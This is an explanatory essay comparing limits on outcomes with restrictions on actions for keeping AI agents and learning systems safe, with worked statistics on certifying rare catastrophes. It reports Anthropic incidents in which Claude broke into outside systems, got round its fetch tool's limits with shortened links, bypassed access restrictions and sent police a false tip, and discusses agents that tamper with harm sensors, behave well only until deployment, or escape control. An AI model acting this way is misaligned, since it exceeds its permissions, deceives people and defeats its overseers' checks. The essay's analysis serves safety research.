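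Suppose the true theory has a prior of 1 in 100 and δ is 0.05. The cut-off is then 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05 per cent. Four theories have posteriors of 60, 30, 9.9 and 0.1 per cent. An untried action is harmless if any of the first three is true, and certain to do harm if the fourth is. The average chance of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.1 per cent, so a guardrail that used this average with a limit of 1 per cent would allow the action. The cautious guardrail blocks it because the fourth theory's posterior is above the cut-off.

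This bound can cover untried actions, because a theory can link them to actions that have been tried. It also holds at all times simultaneously, so the user doesn't have to divide δ among repeated decisions.

The cut-off depends on the true theory's prior probability. If that probability is one in a million instead of one in 100, the cut-off falls to 0.000005 per cent, and even very implausible theories can block an action. The user doesn't know which theory is true, so they can only guess how low to set the cut-off. If the true theory isn't on the list, this guarantee doesn't apply.

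Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a game with ten actions, each with ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list determined which features earned rewards, and all 1,024 possible lists were equally likely at first. The game exploded if a reward was too high, to imitate cases where profit conflicts with safety. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 steps for each setting.

With a very low cut-off, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With a very high cut-off, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. At intermediate cut-offs, the guardrail did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. With a prior of 1/1,024 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee requires a cut-off below about 0.005 per cent, so in this game the settings with a useful guarantee were overcautious and left the agent with little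 to do.

The limit on each action also has to be low, since a 10 per cent risk per action compounds to 93 per cent over 25 steps. When the guardrail rejected every action, the game ended, so even this method needs a safe way to stop.

Outside such small games, nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly. Bengio and colleagues suggest using neural networks to estimate them, but warn that an agent might learn to exploit the networks' errors. An agent might also tamper with the sensor that records harm. One theory might predict when harm happens and another when the sensor records it. Their predictions match as long as the sensor works, so the data can't show which theory is right. But if the first theory counts interfering with the sensor as harm, and both theories are above the cut-off, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

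The table compares the methods:

| Method | What the user needs | Guarantee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal policy control | A safe policy and records of its use | Average loss close to a chosen limit | Can't take actions that the safe policy never takes |
| Gradual trials | A fallback well within the limit, and a maximum harm per mistake | Average harm within the limit | Little protection for the first people who get the new action |
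| Abstention | A harmless option, and rewards that change gradually | Regret per round approaches zero | Tolerates larger losses the longer the agent will run |
| Mentor | A trustworthy mentor, and a prior that includes the truth | Eventually does at least as well as the mentor | The agent's own choices may be unsafe |
| Risk estimates | Estimates that are never too low, and reliable checks | Checks and regret grow more slowly than decisions | New actions may need a check every time |
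| Pre-trained safety policy | A realistic simulator | None | Fails in situations it has practised too little |
| Bayesian harm bound | A list of theories that includes the true one, with enough prior weight | With probability 1 − δ, never underestimates harm | May block almost everything |

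## When are limits on outcomes unsuitable for catastrophic harms?

A limit on outcomes works by counting them. In the insulin study, the simulated patient had low blood sugar often enough to count, for about 15 minutes a day. A safety test has far fewer occurrences to count when the harm is so large or irreversible that even one is unacceptable, because such harms are rare. They also can't be undone and can be hidden in an average, and even a small chance of approving a bad policy may be too high.

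### Rare harms

Suppose a user wants 95 per cent confidence that a policy causes a catastrophe in fewer than one case in a million. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing m harmless cases in a row is (1 − p)^m. We set p to one in a million and this chance to 0.05, and solve for m:

m = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 3 million.

This is the exact binomial bound. It applies to independent cases with a yes-or-no label, recorded under the policy in question. Hoeffding's inequality, the basis of the strict safety test, needs far more cases because it ignores how little such labels vary when harm is rare:

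| Limit on the harm rate | Harmless cases needed, exact bound | Harmless cases needed, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 600 |
| 1% | 299 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1.5 trillion |

Part of the difficulty comes from the choice of bound. The exact bound requires about 3/p cases for a limit of p. For a one-in-a-million limit, Hoeffding's inequality requires 500,000 times as many.

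A patient who provides one record a day would still need about 8,200 years to provide three million cases. Rarity is also a problem for heavily used systems. A popular AI system may handle three million requests in a day, but it needs a lower limit on the chance of catastrophe per use because it has more chances to cause one. Suppose the user wants 95 per cent confidence that the chance of even one catastrophe in the next N uses is below 1 per cent. The rate per use must then be below about 0.01/N, and showing that takes about 300N harmless trials. At a constant rate of use, a company would need 300 years of harmless records to certify one more year.

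The policy also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If the limit is one in a million and the policy's true rate is half that, it has a 22 per cent chance of getting through 3 million trials without a catastrophe. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74 per cent. If the user's limit is zero, no number of harmless trials is enough, because the upper bound never reaches zero.

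All these figures assume that somebody notices every harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates how hard that is. The company, which makes the Claude models, first examined about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. It found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

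Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. Neither rate is a good estimate of the risk in other settings. All four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. Most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so including them lowers the rate but adds little evidence about what Claude does when it is connected.

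### Counting near misses

The best reply to rarity is to count something more common that comes before the catastrophe. Aircraft seldom collide, but they come too close to each other more often, and a limit on those near misses takes less data. If every catastrophe starts as a near miss, then

catastrophe rate = near-miss rate × share of near misses that end in catastrophe.

Suppose the user wants to show that each factor is below one in 1,000, so that their product is below one in a million. If δ = 0.05 is split evenly between the two factors, about 3,700 cases without a near miss are enough to bound the near-miss rate.

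The other factor, how often near misses turn into catastrophes, is hard to estimate from experience. To show that fewer than one near miss in 1,000 ends in catastrophe, the user needs about 3,700 near misses without a catastrophe. If near misses happen once in 1,000 cases, collecting that many takes 3.7 million cases, more than the direct test needed. Near misses therefore reduce the amount of data needed only when the user has another way to learn that rate, such as engineering knowledge or a simulator that starts its runs on the verge of failure.

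To limit near misses, the user also has to know how the catastrophe comes about, which is much of the knowledge needed to restrict actions. The main attraction of specifying outcomes was that a doctor could recognise low blood sugar without knowing which settings caused it. If a catastrophe can happen by another path, with no near miss on the way, the limit does not cover it. A learning algorithm may even select policies that take such paths, since it searches for policies with a high score and few recorded near misses. This is a smaller worry for aircraft, where engineers have studied the paths to disaster for decades, than for a new kind of AI system.

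### Harm that nobody can undo

In principle, a policy can pass a safety test without causing a catastrophe, since the harmless cases are the evidence. But if the policy is unsafe, the user learns this only by suffering the harm that the test was meant to prevent. For example, if the policy's true rate is one catastrophe in 1,000 cases, the first catastrophe in a test planned for 3 million trials would occur, on average, after about 1,000 trials.

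Using old records avoids this problem. But if the baseline policy never caused a catastrophe in those records, every candidate policy has an estimated catastrophe rate of zero, and the algorithm cannot learn which ones are worse.

Three million simulated runs may be easy to carry out and would hurt nobody, but they can miss catastrophes that would happen in the real world. Barrington (2023) points out in *Absolutist AI* that a simulation never models every relevant feature of the real world, so some policies that succeed in it will fail outside. Even a tiny gap matters when the harm is rare. Suppose the simulator leaves out a situation that comes up once in 100,000 real cases and always ends in catastrophe. The true rate is then at least ten times the one-in-a-million limit, and no number of simulated runs would reveal it.

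Barrington adds that a system that keeps learning after deployment will learn from data its designers don't control, as when Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up racism from its users.

Running an AI in a simulation is safe only if the environment is actually simulated. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulated environment without internet access, but the systems it broke into were real.

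### Averages that hide the worst cases

Suppose one policy has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a loss of 1, and another has a 1 in a million chance of causing a loss of 10,000. Both have an average loss of 0.01, so a limit on the average treats them alike.

A user who cares about the second kind of loss can limit the tail instead. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of, for example, the worst 10 per cent of outcomes. Ordinary importance weighting estimates only the mean. In *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021), Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, several of whom helped develop the Seldonian framework, extended this method to CVaR and almost any other measure.

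Their method estimates the whole distribution of scores, where a low score is bad. To estimate the new policy's chance of scoring 20 or less, it counts each old record as 1 if its score was 20 or less and as 0 otherwise, multiplies by the record's importance weight, and takes the average. It puts a confidence bound on this chance and does the same at other scores, dividing δ among the bounds. The chance of scoring at most 30 can't be lower than the chance of scoring at most 20, so a few bounds are enough to enclose the whole distribution. The method then searches all the distributions that fit between the bounds for the one with the worst tail.

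For example, suppose scores run from 0 to 100, and the data show that at most 3 per cent of cases score 20 or less and at most 12 per cent score 50 or less. In the worst distribution that fits, 3 per cent of cases score 0 and another 9 per cent score just above 20. The worst tenth of cases then averages about 14, because three-tenths of them score 0 and the rest score about 20. The user can be confident that the true CVaR is at least 14.

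Now suppose the lowest possible score is −1,000,000 instead of 0, and the records stay the same. The worst distribution puts the 3 per cent at −1,000,000, and the bound falls to about −300,000. To get it back above zero, the user would have to show that no more than about two cases in a million score 20 or less. Even with direct records of the new policy, this takes about 1.5 million cases, all scoring above 20.

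A tail measure distinguishes rare disasters from frequent small losses, but it still requires data about the disasters. Chandak and colleagues also assume that scores have a finite minimum. For an outcome such as human extinction, that minimum is hard to set, and the bound depends almost entirely on it. Like ordinary importance weighting, their method also handles untried actions and long series of decisions poorly.

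### A smaller failure probability

The remaining objection is to δ, because few people would accept a 1 in 20 chance of approving a policy that breaks a limit on catastrophes.

This objection has the best answer, because the number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises the number of harmless cases needed to show that a one-in-a-million limit is met from 3 million to about 14 million. A user who can collect 3 million cases may be able to collect 14 million.

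But δ covers only the risk that the data are unrepresentative by chance. Suppose there is one chance in 100 that the simulator has a serious flaw, that people will use the policy in different conditions, or that the labels miss the harm. The overall chance of approving a bad policy may then be close to 1 per cent, whether δ is one in a thousand or one in a billion. Once δ is small enough, checking these assumptions reduces the risk more than lowering δ further.

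With the t-test, lowering δ may have no effect. If no catastrophe appears in the data, the margin is zero for every δ, so the policy always passes.

### The case for restricting actions

The case for restricting actions is strongest for systems that can tell when someone is testing them. A safety test assumes that the system will behave in use as it did in the recorded data. *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (Osogami, 2025) gives the example of an agent that acts harmlessly until a set date after deployment. Three million harmless trials before that date would be no evidence of how the agent behaves afterwards.

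Osogami draws on a 2024 *Science* article by Michael Cohen and others about agents that could plan over long periods far better than people can. Testing such an agent in the real world would be dangerous, because it might deceive people and escape their control. Testing it in a simulation might reveal nothing, because the agent could behave well until it was deployed. Cohen and his colleagues conclude that regulators should not permit the development of such agents if they are dangerously capable, and that regulators should judge this by the resources used for training.

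The argument applies only to agents that have goals in conflict with their operators' goals and can reliably recognise tests. An insulin calculator meets neither condition, so a large enough trial of such a system is informative. If an agent meets both, collecting more test data does not solve the problem.

Osogami prefers to restrict what agents do, rather than how much computation goes into training them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but an agent can gain much of its ability from reasoning done after training, which the threshold does not count. Limits on harmful states of the world require someone to define and observe those states, and nobody can list every situation that might lead to human extinction. An agent's developers, however, know which actions it can take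 and can record each one.

Osogami's main concern is long sequences. Designers can usually remove obviously harmful actions one by one, and a few harmless actions in a row are seldom dangerous. But nobody can be sure about thousands or millions of actions that an agent has chosen to work together. The simplest rule is a maximum length:

1. Collect evidence that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk.
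2. Allow the agent to take T actions in a row without human intervention.
3. After T actions, require it to stop and consult a person. A new sequence can then begin.

If several agents work together, their actions count jointly.

This rule is appealing because an inspector can enforce it without predicting any outcome. However, its first step brings back the counting problem. If "very low risk" means less than one catastrophe in a million sequences, each increase in T takes 3 million harmless sequences, and raising T from 10 actions to 1,000 one at a time takes about 3 billion. For the similar case of judging whole agents, Osogami suggests weaker evidence, such as a period without symptoms of unacceptable behaviour. This evidence is easier to get but rules out much less.

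The rule also ignores the situation in which the sequence starts. To justify this, Osogami notes that in some mathematical models of decision-making, the starting point stops affecting what happens after enough steps, but concedes that this is generally not true of the real world. The difference matters for catastrophes because an irreversible harm is a situation that can never be left, and these models contain no such situations.

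### Absolute prohibitions

Barrington's argument is about how the system itself makes decisions. An "absolutist" AI has duties, such as not killing people, that no amount of benefit can outweigh. It maximises value only among the actions that its duties allow.

One reason to want a prohibition is that the system's goals may be mistaken. Suppose an AI concludes that it should kill millions of innocent people. Either its designers would really want this, or a fault in the AI led it to this conclusion. If the chance beforehand was one in a billion that the designers would want it and one in a million that such a fault would occur, the fault is about 1,000 times as likely to explain the conclusion. A prohibition will therefore almost always improve the AI's behaviour.

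Another reason applies even if the system has the goals it was given. Barrington imagines an AI that maximises wellbeing and finds that the resources needed for 100 happy people could support a million artificial beings, each ten times happier. It might then replace humanity with them. An absolute duty rules this out without requiring the AI to believe anything false about the value of such beings. A duty not to interfere with a shutdown button would let people switch the system off even if it would prefer to keep running.

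Prohibitions also help with exploration. Barrington argues that a learning system loses little by never trying mass killing, because such an act is extremely unlikely to be the best one. This is a good answer to the "Heaven or Hell" problem when people already know which door to avoid, but it doesn't help with an untried drug that might be a cure or a poison.

Almost any action carries some risk of killing someone, so an absolute duty needs a rule for small risks. Barrington's rule is to calculate the expected size of the violation and round it. If the system counts expected deaths and rounds to the nearest 0.01, it may drive to a shop with a one-in-ten-million chance of killing one person, because the expected deaths round to zero. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths and is forbidden. A simpler rule that ignored every chance below one in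 100,000 would allow both.

Rounding creates a loophole because a system could split one certain killing into 1,000 actions, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of death. The expected deaths from each action round to zero, but together they add up to one. Barrington proposes rounding down less once the system has taken some risk. This resembles dividing δ among repeated runs of a Seldonian algorithm.

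The need for probabilities shows that Barrington's duties are not purely restrictions on actions. "Do not kill" describes an action by its result, so the system has to predict which of its actions would kill. If it underestimates the risk, it will break the duty without knowing it. Blocking a named action, such as opening a network connection, doesn't require the system to predict anything, but a person has to know in advance that the action is dangerous.

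### What restrictions miss and what they block

Lists of forbidden actions are incomplete. In the insulin study, even a narrow range of settings included dangerous ones. Advanced agents can also look for gaps in the lists. Barrington gives the example of an AI that is forbidden to kill people and instead makes them so miserable that they kill themselves. The prohibition would then make things no better, and perhaps worse.

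Lists of forbidden combinations are even harder to complete. An agent with 100 permitted actions can perform 10²⁰ sequences of ten, far too many to inspect. Osogami's length limit avoids the list by treating all long sequences as suspect, but the difficulty is then in defining a single action. Running a program might count as one action even if the program sends a million messages. Osogami leaves this open, along with how to make an agent stop when it reaches the limit. The proposal also has no solution for several agents whose actions combine without coordination.

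Strict restrictions can also prevent useful actions. A cap on insulin doses that protects against low blood sugar may leave a patient's very high blood sugar untreated. An agent limited to 1,000 actions may stop halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new server. Osogami accepts that the proposal would delay the spread of autonomous agents, and regards this as its purpose. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how bad the prevented harm would be and on what people lose in the meantime.

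Sometimes the forbidden action is the one that would protect people. Barrington describes a man, Ronnie, who is pointing a revolver at a woman, Amber. Only one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the first chamber is the loaded one, pulling the trigger kills Amber, but not pulling it results in many other deaths. Otherwise, pulling the trigger only frightens her. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives.

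If Ronnie knows that the first chamber is loaded, the duty forbids pulling the trigger, and many people die. If he knows that it is empty, he has no reason to frighten Amber by pulling it. But if he doesn't know, and a 1 per cent risk is rounded to zero, the small chance of saving many people becomes a reason to shoot. That reason depends on his not knowing whether the chamber is loaded, since either answer would lead him to refuse. Barrington accepts that this is odd but argues that it doesn't make absolutist systems irrational. Even so, anyone writing an absolute rule for a machine has to decide whether the machine should stand by when the first chamber is loaded.

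### Anthropic's suspension of internet access

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

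Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the four break-ins it had reported earlier. The cases show a company choosing between the two kinds of limit, though none of them was a catastrophe.

*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the findings, reports that the cases Anthropic described in detail arose during ordinary work such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms. In most of them, Claude couldn't finish the task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian news article, that the company found these cases in a review that began in July, and that one model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

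Anthropic responded by suspending live web access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed its security and monitoring measures (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

This is an action restriction because it blocks a class of actions in advance, whatever their effects. During these evaluations, Claude can neither submit a false police report nor read a harmless encyclopedia page on the live web. An outcome specification would have left the connection open and limited the results, for example to at most one unauthorised action on a real website in 100,000 evaluation runs. Anthropic would then have needed about 300,000 runs without such an action to show with 95 per cent confidence that a new model met the limit. Any failures during those runs would have affected real websites, and the company might not have noticed them until months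 later.

The case also suggests that a narrow restriction may not be enough. The fetching tool already had limits, and Claude got around them with shortened links. A longer list of forbidden addresses might have failed in the same way. Disconnecting the system from the internet would leave it no route to any website, but someone has to do this correctly, and in the earlier break-ins there was supposed to be no internet access at all.

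The suspension also has a drawback. An evaluation without the live web can't fully show how a model will behave on it, which is a mild version of the dilemma that Cohen and colleagues described in *Science*. The suspension also applies only to internal evaluations, while users continue to give agents unclear tasks on the open web. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic thinks that stating the target, the permitted actions and the network boundaries more clearly might have prevented some of the failures. Since unclear tasks come up every day in real use, the company also relies on training and automated classifiers.

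### Choosing a limit

A limit on outcomes suits harms that people can recognise and recover from, and that happen often enough to appear in the data they can collect. The data has to resemble future use, and there should be a harmless policy to keep using if the algorithm finds no solution. The limit is most useful when nobody knows what causes the harm, as with the gap between groups in the hiring problem or the settings of an insulin calculator.

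Restricting actions is better when a single failure would be intolerable and people know which few actions make it possible. The restriction works best when something outside the learning system enforces it, such as a disconnected cable or a pump that can't deliver more than a certain dose. Blocking the action must also be safe. If stopping could be as harmful as acting, as with a drone in flight, the system needs a tested way to recover.

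Many systems need both limits on outcomes and restrictions on what the system can do, and the two can support each other. The bound on the worst tenth of outcomes was 14 when the lowest possible score was 0, but about −300,000 when the lowest possible score was −1,000,000. No realistic amount of data would have closed that gap, but a restriction that makes the worst outcomes physically impossible could. A Seldonian algorithm can then choose among the remaining policies and limit the ordinary harms, whose causes are harder to foresee. Records of near misses can show where the restriction is too loose. Loosening the restriction calls for more caution than tightening it, because a long run without accidents may only show that the restriction was working.

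Neither limiting outcomes nor prohibiting specific actions is enough for an agent that can recognise tests and needs wide freedom to act in order to be useful. Its test results are poor evidence of safety, and nobody can list every dangerous combination of actions. Cohen et al. propose restricting the people who would build such agents.
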